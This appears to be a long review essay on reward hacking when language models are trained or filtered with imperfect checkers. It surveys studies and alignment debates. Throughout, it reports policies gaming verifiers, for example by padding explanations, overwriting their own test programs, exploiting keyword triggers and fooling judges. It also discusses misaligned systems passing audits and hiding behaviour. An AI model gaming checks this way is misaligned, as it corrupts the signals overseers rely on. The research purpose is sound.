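An audit by language models can fail because answers that fool the checker may also fool the auditor. In a case the survey describes, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies' answers also fooled the stronger judge used as the standard, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

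### Padding, with an exact audit

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true reward. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action depending on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can work out which features determined any decision. The model being trained has to explain a decision by citing those features, and its true reward falls if it leaves one out or cites an irrelevant one.

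One of the flawed checkers asks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Suppose that three features settle it and the others are irrelevant. An explanation that cites exactly those three gets full marks from both the flawed checker and the true reward. If the explanation cites eight features, including the three, the flawed checker still gives full marks. The true reward combines precision and recall, the shares of cited features that are relevant and of relevant features that are cited:

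2 × (3/8) × 1 / (3/8 + 1) = 0.55.

The policy, a four-billion-parameter model, started with a true reward of 0.731. After 150 steps of training on the true reward, it averaged 0.871 on new sets of rules. When it trained on the flawed checker instead, its score from that checker was 0.940, but its true reward fell to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with features, citing an average of 7.5 and 8.6 of the ten by the end of two runs. The explanations didn't become unusually long, so a length limit would not have caught the exploit.

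A second generous checker, which counted the relevant features in an explanation but ignored the irrelevant ones, had a similar effect. It gave a reward of 0.974 when the true reward was 0.692. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the first experiment with other models, software and settings. In all ten replication runs, training against the flawed checker produced a policy with a lower true reward than training against the exact one, and in seven the difference was larger than two standard errors. The size of the difference varied too much to predict, and all the runs used fairly small models on the same narrow kind of task.

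### Fixed programs

The checkers that rewarded padding were fixed programs, as were some of those that AlphaEvolve's search exploited. Gupta and Joshi give another example from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026). The task was to infer a general logical rule from labelled examples, and the checker tested whether the proposed rule gave each example the right label. Policies learned to pass by listing each example's label without finding a rule. One model trained with RLVR did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

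In Helff and colleagues' own training experiment, the checker's reward and the true reward began to separate at about step 250, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. The shortcut became more common with longer training and with more reasoning effort. The checker was never wrong about a label, and it accepted wrong answers only because it tested the labels rather than whether the answer stated a rule, as the researchers wanted. It could have been a very accurate filter for a generator that always tried to state a rule.

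A policy that can write to its test files can change the checker itself. In an experiment by Wu and Tang (2026), policies could overwrite the program that evaluated their code. At first they tried this, failed, and went back to solving the problems. Later they succeeded, most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems.

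Lambert may still be right that verifiable rewards are, on average, much less prone to over-optimisation than learned ones. But this requires that the checking program tests the property the engineer cares about and that the policy cannot change the program.

### One checker in both roles

The most direct test of the argument would use the same checker, generator and problems for filtering and for training, and audit both results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made an early comparison of this kind in 2022. They applied best-of-n and reinforcement learning to the same learned reward models and used another learned model in place of the truth. For RLVR, Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has directly measured how much testing a checker on fixed answers understates the exploitable false positives that a policy produces in training.

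Without that measurement, the best evidence comes from studies that report both a checker's accuracy on fixed answers and the result of training on it. Huang and colleagues did this for their five checkers, although the fixed answers came from a different generator. Arunkumar and colleagues provide a similar comparison, having measured each checker's "selection error" before training. Selection error is the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations that differ in quality, with a tie counting as half an error.

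The checker that rewarded padding had a selection error of 21%, so as a filter it would choose the better of two explanations 79% of the time. Another checker, which checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision, had a selection error of 50%, no better than chance. Yet training on this second checker ended with a true reward of 0.714, compared with 0.667 for the one that rewarded padding.

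The useless filter did little damage because it gave nearly every explanation the same reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps had nothing to reinforce. The difference between 0.714 and 0.667 is small, and the researchers constructed the test explanations instead of sampling them from the policy. But both results are far below the 0.871 from training on the true reward, and only training on the better filter led the policy to pad its explanations.

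A checker's accuracy on fixed data still partly predicts how well it works in training. The survey cites a study by Yan and colleagues (2026) in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. The strong and weak rubric judges roughly fit this pattern. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker is an exception, because the policy exploited it during training even though it was over 95% accurate on the fixed answers when combined with the rules.

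High accuracy on a fixed test therefore doesn't show whether a new checker can safely supply a reward. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for AI agents that carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone, and recommends it for RLVR. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the checker agreed with the human labels 98% of the time and had a precision of 99%, compared with 53% for a language-model judge on its own. This makes it a strong candidate for filtering similar attempts. Its design is a better guide than its accuracy to whether it is suitable for training. It compares names and fixed values exactly, uses a language model only for flexible text, and includes checks meant to prevent exploitation.

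## When does training on a flawed checker do little harm?

Several groups have trained policies on checkers that were wrong at least a fifth of the time, and the policies lost little accuracy. Other policies have learned to fool judges that made far fewer mistakes. The difference is mostly due to whether the policy can cause the checker's errors.

### Random errors weaken the signal without reversing it

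Suppose an engineer takes a perfect checker and flips some of its verdicts at random, with one chance of a flip for correct answers and another for wrong ones. A correct answer then earns an average reward of t and a wrong one an average of f, the two acceptance rates from the ceiling formula. What training can learn from is the gap between them:

J = t − f = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

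J is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts answers at random, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time, and a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so J is 0.7.

| | Perfect checker | Checker with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a correct answer | 1 | 0.9 |
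| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average reward overall | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answer, minus the overall average | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| Wrong answer, minus the overall average | −0.30 | −0.21 |

Both weights in the last two rows shrink to 0.7 times their original size and keep their signs. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is slightly higher with the noisy checker (0.49 instead of 0.46), so about 65% of the original signal remains.

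Filtering works less well with this checker. By the ceiling formula, a random pick from the accepted answers is right at most 0.27/0.41, or 66%, of the time, however many candidates the engineer samples. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so the random mistakes largely cancel out and the policy can in principle improve well past 66%. With errors of this kind, a checker can be too inaccurate for filtering but still good enough for training, the reverse of what one would expect from the argument.

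### How fast and how far

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do over a whole GRPO run. In their simplest case, a problem has one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer. If w is the probability of the wrong one, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then

rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether w rises or falls. If J is positive, w falls toward zero, and more noise only slows the fall. If J is zero, w stays the same on average, and if J is negative, w rises toward 1. With many kinds of wrong answer, a positive J also spreads the remaining wrong probability more evenly among them, whereas a policy that exploits a checker concentrates on one kind.

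One experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, flipping the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. The training used no KL penalty, and each setting was run five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
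| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change at J = 0 is clear. In the two settings with a J of 0.3, false positives also do more harm than false negatives, which the formula may explain. At the starting accuracy, σ is about 0.44 if the checker accepts 70% of wrong programs, but only 0.19 if it rejects 70% of correct ones, so the checker with only false negatives starts out giving a signal about 2.3 times as strong.

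The runs lasted 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether the noisy ones would have caught up with more training. For an engineer with a fixed budget, slower learning would mean lower accuracy.

A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. The formula for the ideal policy still holds if we replace each answer's actual reward with its average reward, so the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of exp(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2 and accuracy starts at 30%, training with a perfect checker raises accuracy to 98.5%, while training with a noisy checker whose J is 0.3 raises it to only 66%. If β is 0.05, training with the same noisy checker raises it to 99.4%, so the loss matters mainly when the penalty is strong.

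### Where the tolerance runs out

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped test results while training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, a new random draw decided whether to reverse the results for all its sampled answers. If the results are reversed 20% of the time, each answer's weight has the right sign 80% of the time and the wrong sign 20%, which leaves 60% of the signal on average.

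With accurate tests, the policy's average validation score late in training was 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. The score stayed within one point of that at every noise level up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. At 40% noise and above, it dropped substantially. These estimates are rough, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

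At the same error rate, flipping answers one at a time lowered the score more than flipping whole groups together. With 10% noise, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups flipped, 0.864 when single answers flipped and 0.854 when single test results flipped, compared with 0.900 without noise. Most of these settings had only one or two runs. J is 0.8 in all three noisy settings, so it doesn't fully determine how much the score drops, even for random errors. This is likely because GRPO strongly reinforces a lone acceptance. Flipping one answer in a group of eight wrong ones creates a lone acceptance, but flipping all eight gives them the same reward, so none is reinforced.

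Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues found an even higher tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025). With the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B went from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where J is zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), also in the survey, El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained with a KL penalty but without the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy, and restoring that limit recovered about six points in a short test.

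So even a usually harmless type of error can hurt training with the wrong model or settings. Flipped verdicts also imitate a real checker poorly, because a real checker tends to make the same mistake whenever it sees the same answer. When Plesner and colleagues had a language model predict the test results instead, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter one. The policy started at 0.487, so training with the weaker judge achieved about half of the possible improvement. They ran the training only once with each judge.

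### Tests that accept the same wrong programs every time

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied non-random errors that occur naturally in a test suite. The original MBPP tests, which limited filtering in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, check each program with about three examples, while MBPP+ has about 105 per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 tasks, using either the original tests or the MBPP+ tests as the reward and keeping everything else the same. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each reward and preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the results.

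The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward, but they scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks graded with the larger test suites (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). False positives made up about 15% of the accepted programs both early in training and at the end.

Training raised accuracy on the new tasks by only two to three points with either set of tests. The data can't quite rule out a gap of 0.75 points, which would be a sizeable part of that gain. Also, some of the programs counted as false positives were correct. Zhang examined all 2,821 and found that about 48% were really wrong, while the others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests.

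Training still had many false positives it could have amplified, but it did not, apparently because the errors had little in common. In about 12% of the groups where the original tests accepted anything, the larger suite rejected every program they accepted, so training reinforced only false positives in those groups. On the task with the largest persistent source of false positives, the 55 that were really wrong were all different programs. The untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs, and Zhang found no sign of programs written to trick the tests. These results fit the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, where training suppressed errors that worked on one problem and amplified those that worked on many.

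Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps, with three runs for each set of tests. The share of accepted programs that were false positives did not rise. For DeepSeek's model, the results were precise enough to suggest that steady growth was unlikely. For Llama-3.2-1B, a rise of about four percentage points would have gone undetected 63% of the time. All the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer and wrote short programs, so a larger model with longer tasks might still find something to exploit.

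Errors tied to single questions can do more harm than this. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) that replaced correct entries in the answer key with wrong answers the model had given. Each wrong entry made the checker reject the right answer as well as accept a wrong one. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the key replaced, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points with all of it replaced. But the policy never found a trick that worked on every question.

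### Two keywords, two outcomes

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of error types. It trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and deliberately introduced particular errors into the checker. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. The same happened when the checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, because the model stopped using that format and then learned normally. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. A model can get around systematic false negatives like these by writing its answers differently.

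Systematic false positives did far more damage. In one setting, the checker accepted any wrong answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting almost everything, so the policy had nothing more to learn. Its accuracy stopped well below the level reached with an accurate checker. In other settings, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain keyword. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% when the keyword was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

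The two keywords affected the rest of the answer differently. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly, so the exploit removed the incentive to improve but did not interfere with the arithmetic. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up output, so every reward for the keyword also reinforced a way of answering that gave wrong results.

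The drop in accuracy followed the product of how often the trigger appeared before training and how much more reward it earned than other answers. Suppose that 5% of a policy's answers contain a keyword and are always wrong, while its other answers are right 40% of the time. If the checker always accepts the keyword, the advantage is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the product is 0.03. If it accepts the keyword only half the time, the advantage is 0.1 and the product is 0.005. In the second case, the advantage disappears once the other answers are right half the time, so a policy that learns the task quickly enough no longer gains by using the keyword. Egashira and colleagues tested a trigger that worked only half the time, and the policy didn't exploit it.

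J can't predict the collapse with "python". The checker accepted every correct answer, so J was 1 − f. Since this is never negative, the formula for random errors would predict improvement or, at worst, no change. The formula fails because it assumes every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. Here, the checker accepted every wrong answer that contained the keyword and rejected the rest. As the policy moved toward the keyword, f rose and J fell, so a value measured before training was soon out of date.

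A higher error rate also doesn't always mean more harm. When one checker accepted wrong numbers spread evenly around the right answer, the policy merely stopped improving. The policy collapsed with another checker, which accepted fewer wrong numbers, but ones spread unevenly around the right answer.

### The same flaw with different policies

Whether training exploits a flaw also depends on the policy. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues let policies overwrite the program that tested them. Only two of eight models learned to do this during reinforcement learning, and their true performance stopped improving. The researchers also fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating, and then ran reinforcement learning. Two of the six, both Qwen models, were cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four, including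 Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

The rates of cheating, two of eight models and two of six, are too close to show that earlier exposure makes more models cheat. The damage was worse with exposure, but in both cases most models never used a fully exploitable flaw during the runs.

A short trial can make a flawed checker look harmless. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted eight biases in judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two, so a 50-step trial would not have shown any difference between the two groups.

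### The pattern across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that an error's effect on training depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and repeat it. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Those that found imperfect checkers good enough had mostly flipped verdicts at random, while those in which training collapsed had mostly used errors triggered by particular outputs, such as judges' acceptance of empty answers.

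The evidence for this pattern is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few used models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. Several main results each come from a single run or a single combination of policy and judge. The survey found no training studies on agents that carry out long tasks, and no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors.

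The reliance on Qwen matters because Qwen models can improve even when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and it still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. If that explanation is right, some of the apparent tolerance for bad checkers in experiments with such models exists because the models memorized test problems.

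The argument's fourth premise is that the policy can reach acceptance more easily or reliably through some false positives than through correct answers. These results show that it holds only in some cases. It can't hold for purely random errors, because no wrong answer is more likely to be accepted than any other. In the runs Zhang tried with the MBPP tests, any advantage the false positives had was too small or too scattered to matter. The premise did hold for the keyword "python", and for a few of the models that could overwrite their own tests. Whether it holds therefore depends on the particular combination of checker and policy. An engineer can't determine this by measuring the checker's error rate, since Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse with a checker that accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

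## Must the checker withstand every possible input?

The checker may not have to judge every possible input correctly, even if a low error rate before training isn't enough. An engineer could require any of three levels of reliability.

| Demand | What the checker must judge correctly | Can an engineer test it before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | Nearly all outputs from the base distribution | Yes, on a labelled sample |
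| Local accuracy | Nearly all outputs that the policy produces at each stage of training | Only in part, because those outputs depend on the checker |
| Full robustness | Every possible output | Not by sampling, because there are far too many |

Local accuracy depends on how often the checker in use at each training step misjudges the current policy's outputs, so the checker can change during training. An engineer who keeps retraining the checker could maintain local accuracy throughout a run, even if no single version would have stayed accurate for all of it.

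A fully robust checker also has local accuracy, and a checker with local accuracy also has base accuracy, because training starts from the base distribution. But a checker can have base accuracy without local accuracy. The one that accepted any answer containing "python" made few errors on the untrained model's answers, but the policy soon produced little except answers the checker wrongly accepted. Local accuracy doesn't guarantee full robustness either. Adversarial strings could easily fool Omni-Judge, yet a small policy trained against it didn't collapse. Surviving one kind of attack doesn't establish even local accuracy, since the process reward model that failed in training had withstood gradient attacks.

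Size doesn't give a learned checker full robustness either. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a policy to write poor, unusual responses that a reward model scores highly. The policy reliably found such responses for large, state-of-the-art reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. An ordinary policy isn't trained specifically to find them, so this result alone doesn't rule out that a reward model could still be accurate on the responses an ordinary policy writes. But adding the adversarial responses to the reward model's training data made later training against it more stable, which suggests that ordinary policies had been running into related weaknesses.

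### Helper models and their incentives

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes the case for something close to full robustness. It considers plans in which a "helper" model assists in training or checking a "main" system, and rates how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have. The ratings are subjective. These are three of the five:

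| Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Source of behaviour to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A reward model is the riskiest case because training rewards the main system for fooling it. Gradient descent, the simple procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, can exploit the reward model even if the main system doesn't understand this and has no goals. Many methods for fooling neural networks are much simpler than the networks they fool. With imitation, the closest equivalent to reward hacking is copying the examples too exactly, which is fairly harmless.

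The auditing tool gets a medium rating for incentive because its verdicts can still influence training. A laboratory that has spent heavily on a model will probably respond to a failed audit by adjusting the training and trying again, so filtering whole models can gradually turn into training on the filter. If an audit wrongly passes a bad model 2% of the time, five attempts raise the chance of a wrong pass to as much as 10%, by the n-fold limit. The chance is higher still if the adjustments happen to make the model better at passing the audit instead of better behaved.

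The post claims that, to the best of its authors' knowledge in 2023, no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. If that is right, every learned reward model has errors that a good enough optimiser could find. The authors would tolerate small losses, and would call the problem solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. They put the chance of solving it before AI transforms the world at 20%, only afterwards at 45%, and never at 35%, so they are more hopeful about methods that work with vulnerable helpers than about making the helpers robust.

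### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

Their main evidence comes from Go, a board game in which a player captures groups of stones by surrounding them. They chose Go because they expected its best programs to be unusually hard to exploit. These programs play far better than people, look many moves ahead, and are designed to beat opponents. The researchers kept a strong program called KataGo fixed and trained an adversary to beat it. KataGo isn't a checker, but this setup is similar to training a policy to get rewards from a fixed checker.

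The adversary beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games after using less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. In its best-known strategy, the cyclic attack, it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo misjudges the ring as safe, and the adversary captures it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports wins even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

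Amateurs can learn to defend against the cyclic attack, so we might expect a superhuman Go program to learn to as well. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, adding positions from the cyclic attack to the program's training games. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary with 6% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It used a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The developer then added examples of this attack and another new one to the training games. A further adversary, using a larger ring, still won 56% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions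 per move.

For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each, they trained the program to beat the latest adversary, then the adversary to beat the improved program. The program quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time and kept beating the earlier ones. But the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but the cyclic attack still worked.

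Most of these attacks were variations on the same ring. The differences were subtle to people and hardly changed how difficult the attack was to stop. Yet a program that had learned to handle one version often failed against the next, because its training had taught it to handle particular shapes without teaching it the general idea.

The Go results apply only partly to training against a checker. While choosing a move, the adversary can run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply, whereas a policy in ordinary reinforcement learning gets only a reward for each finished answer. Without this kind of search, the adversary that had won 81% of games won only 13%. A Go adversary also can't realistically beat a superhuman program except by finding a flaw, whereas a policy that can solve some of its problems can earn rewards by solving them. The Go results are therefore most relevant to problems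 that the policy can't yet solve, where rare tricks also get the strongest reinforcement.

### Agents that aim for high grades

Some alignment researchers worry about full robustness for a different reason, which concerns agents that make plans. Suppose an AI system designs bridges, and a grader predicts how safe an experienced engineer would consider each design. If the system aims to find the design with the highest grade, every flaw in the grader is useful to it. A meaningless drawing that gets an absurdly high grade is better, by the system's own standard, than any sound bridge.

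Searching more widely makes this worse because the highest of many estimates is usually an overestimate, an effect called the optimiser's curse. Suppose all the designs are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve. The top grade among ten designs will then overstate the design's quality by about 1.5 standard deviations of those errors on average, and the top grade among a million by about 4.9. This is a small increase for searching 100,000 times as many designs. The serious danger comes from graders with a few enormous errors, because a wide search will pick the designs with those errors first. Learned checkers that give top marks to empty answers have errors of this kind.

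The researchers who make this argument don't expect anyone to build a grader that could withstand a superhuman planner, so they recommend against building agents that aim for high grades. They distinguish such agents from those that were only graded during training. Rewards make some habits more likely, but they don't necessarily make the agent aim for rewards. For example, a system trained on grades might come to care about building sound bridges. It would still compare designs and estimate how safe each one was, but it would try to avoid errors in its estimates, while a system that aimed for high grades would look for them.

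If this distinction is right, the grader used in training needs only local accuracy, meaning it must be right on the outputs that shape the policy, not on every possible input. The policy that learned to write "python" didn't need to look for flaws in the checker, because training reinforced whatever had earned a reward. AlphaEvolve came closer to aiming for a grade when its language model was shown high-scoring programs, was asked for better ones, and proposed prompt injection.

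Critics object that training can instil a slightly wrong aim. If the grader favours neat drawings, the system may come to care about neat drawings and pursue them as hard as another system would pursue high grades. Supporters of the distinction reply that an aim can be imperfect in many ways without causing disaster. Two engineers with different tastes will both build bridges that stand up, but if a system seeks high grades, a single large flaw anywhere in the grader is enough to cause disaster. This reply assumes that training has produced roughly the right aim, which would require a good grader.

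Critics also doubt that a grader has to be right about every plan. It could examine the system's reasoning as well as the finished plan, reject any plan that depends on confusing the grader, and improve as the system improves. It would then need to withstand only the system it was grading. The difference between the two kinds of agent may also be one of degree, because people who care about the right things still talk themselves into bad ideas, especially when they consider many. Both sides rely mostly on thought experiments. The distinction still matters when a grader is only locally accurate, because a policy that came to aim for high grades could start using flaws that training had never rewarded.

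### A checker that keeps up with the policy

In the discussion of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a commenter argued that local accuracy is enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge the outputs of a model (the policy), a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the policy trains on the reward model. If people keep judging new outputs during training, they will see the policy's exploits and mark them down, and the reward model will learn to do the same. Training with a reward model that isn't robust then needs more human judgements, but it doesn't fail.

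Collecting more human judgements helps only if people recognise the exploits. The original post cites a robot that was trained to grasp an object but only appeared to do so, and human judges approved. If an exploit fools the judges as well as the reward model, collecting more of their judgements reinforces it.

The corrections must also arrive in time. Suppose 0.1% of a policy's outputs use a trick, this share doubles every 20 steps while it is small, and people judge 500 outputs every 50 steps. After 50 steps, the trick appears in about 0.6% of outputs, so people have a 94% chance of seeing at least one example and will see about three on average. If the reward model can learn from three examples, the trick never becomes common. But if the share doubles every five steps, the trick will appear in nearly all outputs by the time people judge the next batch.

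One of the post's authors accepted much of this argument. He agreed that the reward model has to be robust only around the current policy, where training is likely to explore, but thought that existing reward models were not robust even there. He also thought that the number of corrections needed might be enormous. Suppose that exploits combine any of 20 stylistic tricks. A reward model that learns what is wrong with each trick needs about 20 corrections, but one that learns only to reject the exact combinations it has seen could need a million.

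The later Go experiments support this concern, since each round of training fixed the current attack but did not protect the program from new variations. But they don't refute the commenter, because in every round the program stayed frozen until the adversary had finished training, whereas frequent human judgements would interrupt an exploit while the policy was still learning it. A fairer test would update the program every few games. It is also encouraging that the improved programs kept beating the old adversaries, because this means new corrections did not undo earlier ones.

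The commenter also expected larger models to learn from fewer human judgements, and pointed to the commercial success of RLHF. The author replied that RLHF works well partly because it mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has. Making a model much better than people at a task might take far more training steps, and people couldn't judge outputs fast enough. The commenter doubted that so much extra training would be necessary. He also suggested avoiding the problem with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The author suspected that this would only hide the problem, because the method is derived from the same training objective.

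They also disagreed about how much a hacked reward model matters. The commenter thought it would produce a less useful model, and that developers would have strong commercial reasons to notice and fix the problem. The author worried that a policy rewarded for bad behaviour might respond to later corrections by hiding it better. Neither offered an experiment that could settle this.

The commenter's defence applies to training in which people keep correcting the checker. It doesn't cover most of the RLVR experiments described above, where the checker stayed the same throughout and so had to remain accurate on whatever the policy learned to produce.

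### How much room for error there is

The distance that a policy moves between updates to the checker puts a limit on how much harm the checker's existing errors can do. Suppose that, as in the running example, false positives make up 2% of the policy's current outputs. Training then moves the policy d nats, measured by the KL divergence of the new policy from the current one. Sorting outputs into just two groups, false positives and everything else, can't increase the KL divergence. The largest possible new share of false positives, p, is therefore the solution above 2% of

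p × ln(p / 0.02) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.98) = d.

| Distance moved (nats) | Largest possible share of false positives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 3.9 | almost 100% |

These are worst cases, in which the policy moves only toward the false positives. If an engineer updates the checker every time the policy has moved 0.1 nats, and each update brings false positives back to 2% of outputs, their share never exceeds 11%, however far the policy moves in total. Without updates, the share has no guaranteed limit once the policy has moved more than 3.9 nats.

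A KL penalty provides a similar guarantee only if it is strong. In the example, the base model's acceptance rate is 32%, so training can raise the average reward by at most 0.68. A policy that scores higher than the base model after the penalty can therefore be at most 0.68/β nats away from it. If β is 1, this is 0.68 nats, and false positives can make up at most 33% of outputs. If β is 0.05, it is 13.6 nats, which is too loose to limit the share of false positives.

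KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so an average change of 0.01 nats per token comes to 4 nats over 400 tokens. For a policy that writes long solutions, base accuracy therefore gives almost no guarantee after even modest training. Keeping each move below 0.1 nats would require very frequent updates. In practice, an engineer who relies on local accuracy is also assuming that training won't move the policy directly toward the checker's errors.

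Greater capability can make a policy more or less likely to do so. A stronger policy can get more of its rewards by doing the task properly, which may be why Qwen2.5-7B exploited its judge less often than a much smaller model did. But it can also produce more elaborate exploits, and it may have learned enough about such checkers to predict their weaknesses before training has rewarded any exploit. The bound in the table still holds for such a policy, but the worst case becomes more realistic.

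It is therefore reasonable to require only local accuracy when training moves the policy slowly, people can recognise its exploits, and the checker learns from their corrections faster than the exploits spread. A checker that stays fixed through a long training run has to be right from the start about everything the policy might learn to produce. Those outputs are only some of the possible inputs, but nobody can list them in advance, so an engineer may have to aim for nearly full robustness.

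A very capable generator can create the same difficulty for filtering. The commenter noted that filtering with a reward model that was always right would be enough to prevent disasters, since it would never give a very bad output a good score. A checker with only base accuracy can't guarantee this if a single bad output would be disastrous. It is especially unreliable if the generator is trying to get such an output past the filter, because the generator could behave well on every output the engineer used to measure the checker.

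## How can an imperfect learned checker be used?

An engineer whose checker is accurate but exploitable can keep it out of training and use it only to select answers. If selection isn't enough, the engineer can train the generator against the checker and add protections, such as searching the checker for flaws in advance, updating it, or auditing some of the answers it accepts.

### Keeping the checker for selection

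Alignment researchers have debated this choice for tests that judge whole AI systems. In one thought experiment, a laboratory has many ideas for training a system, but only 10% of them would produce an aligned one (a system with the goals its developers intended). A test passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned system's parameters can turn a fail into a pass.

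Suppose the laboratory picks ideas at random, trains a system with each, and keeps the first one that passes. Out of every 100 systems, about 18 pass, and half of those are aligned. The system it keeps therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. The laboratory needs between five and six attempts on average to find a system that passes.

If the laboratory instead penalises failure during training, the chance may stay at 10%. Training can make the small change that lets a misaligned system pass, and then nearly every system passes, whatever its goals. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a guess about how training would go. Similarly, a French test that asks people to translate one sentence works on strangers in the street, but not on people who saw the sentence on a poster and had time to look it up.

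Supporters of this argument conclude that a laboratory that detects misalignment can discard the system and try another method, instead of halting development or training against the detector. They concede that this doesn't help much if aligned systems are very rare and the test is weak. If 1% of systems are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. They also concede that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than picking ideas at random.

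### When training on the test could be better

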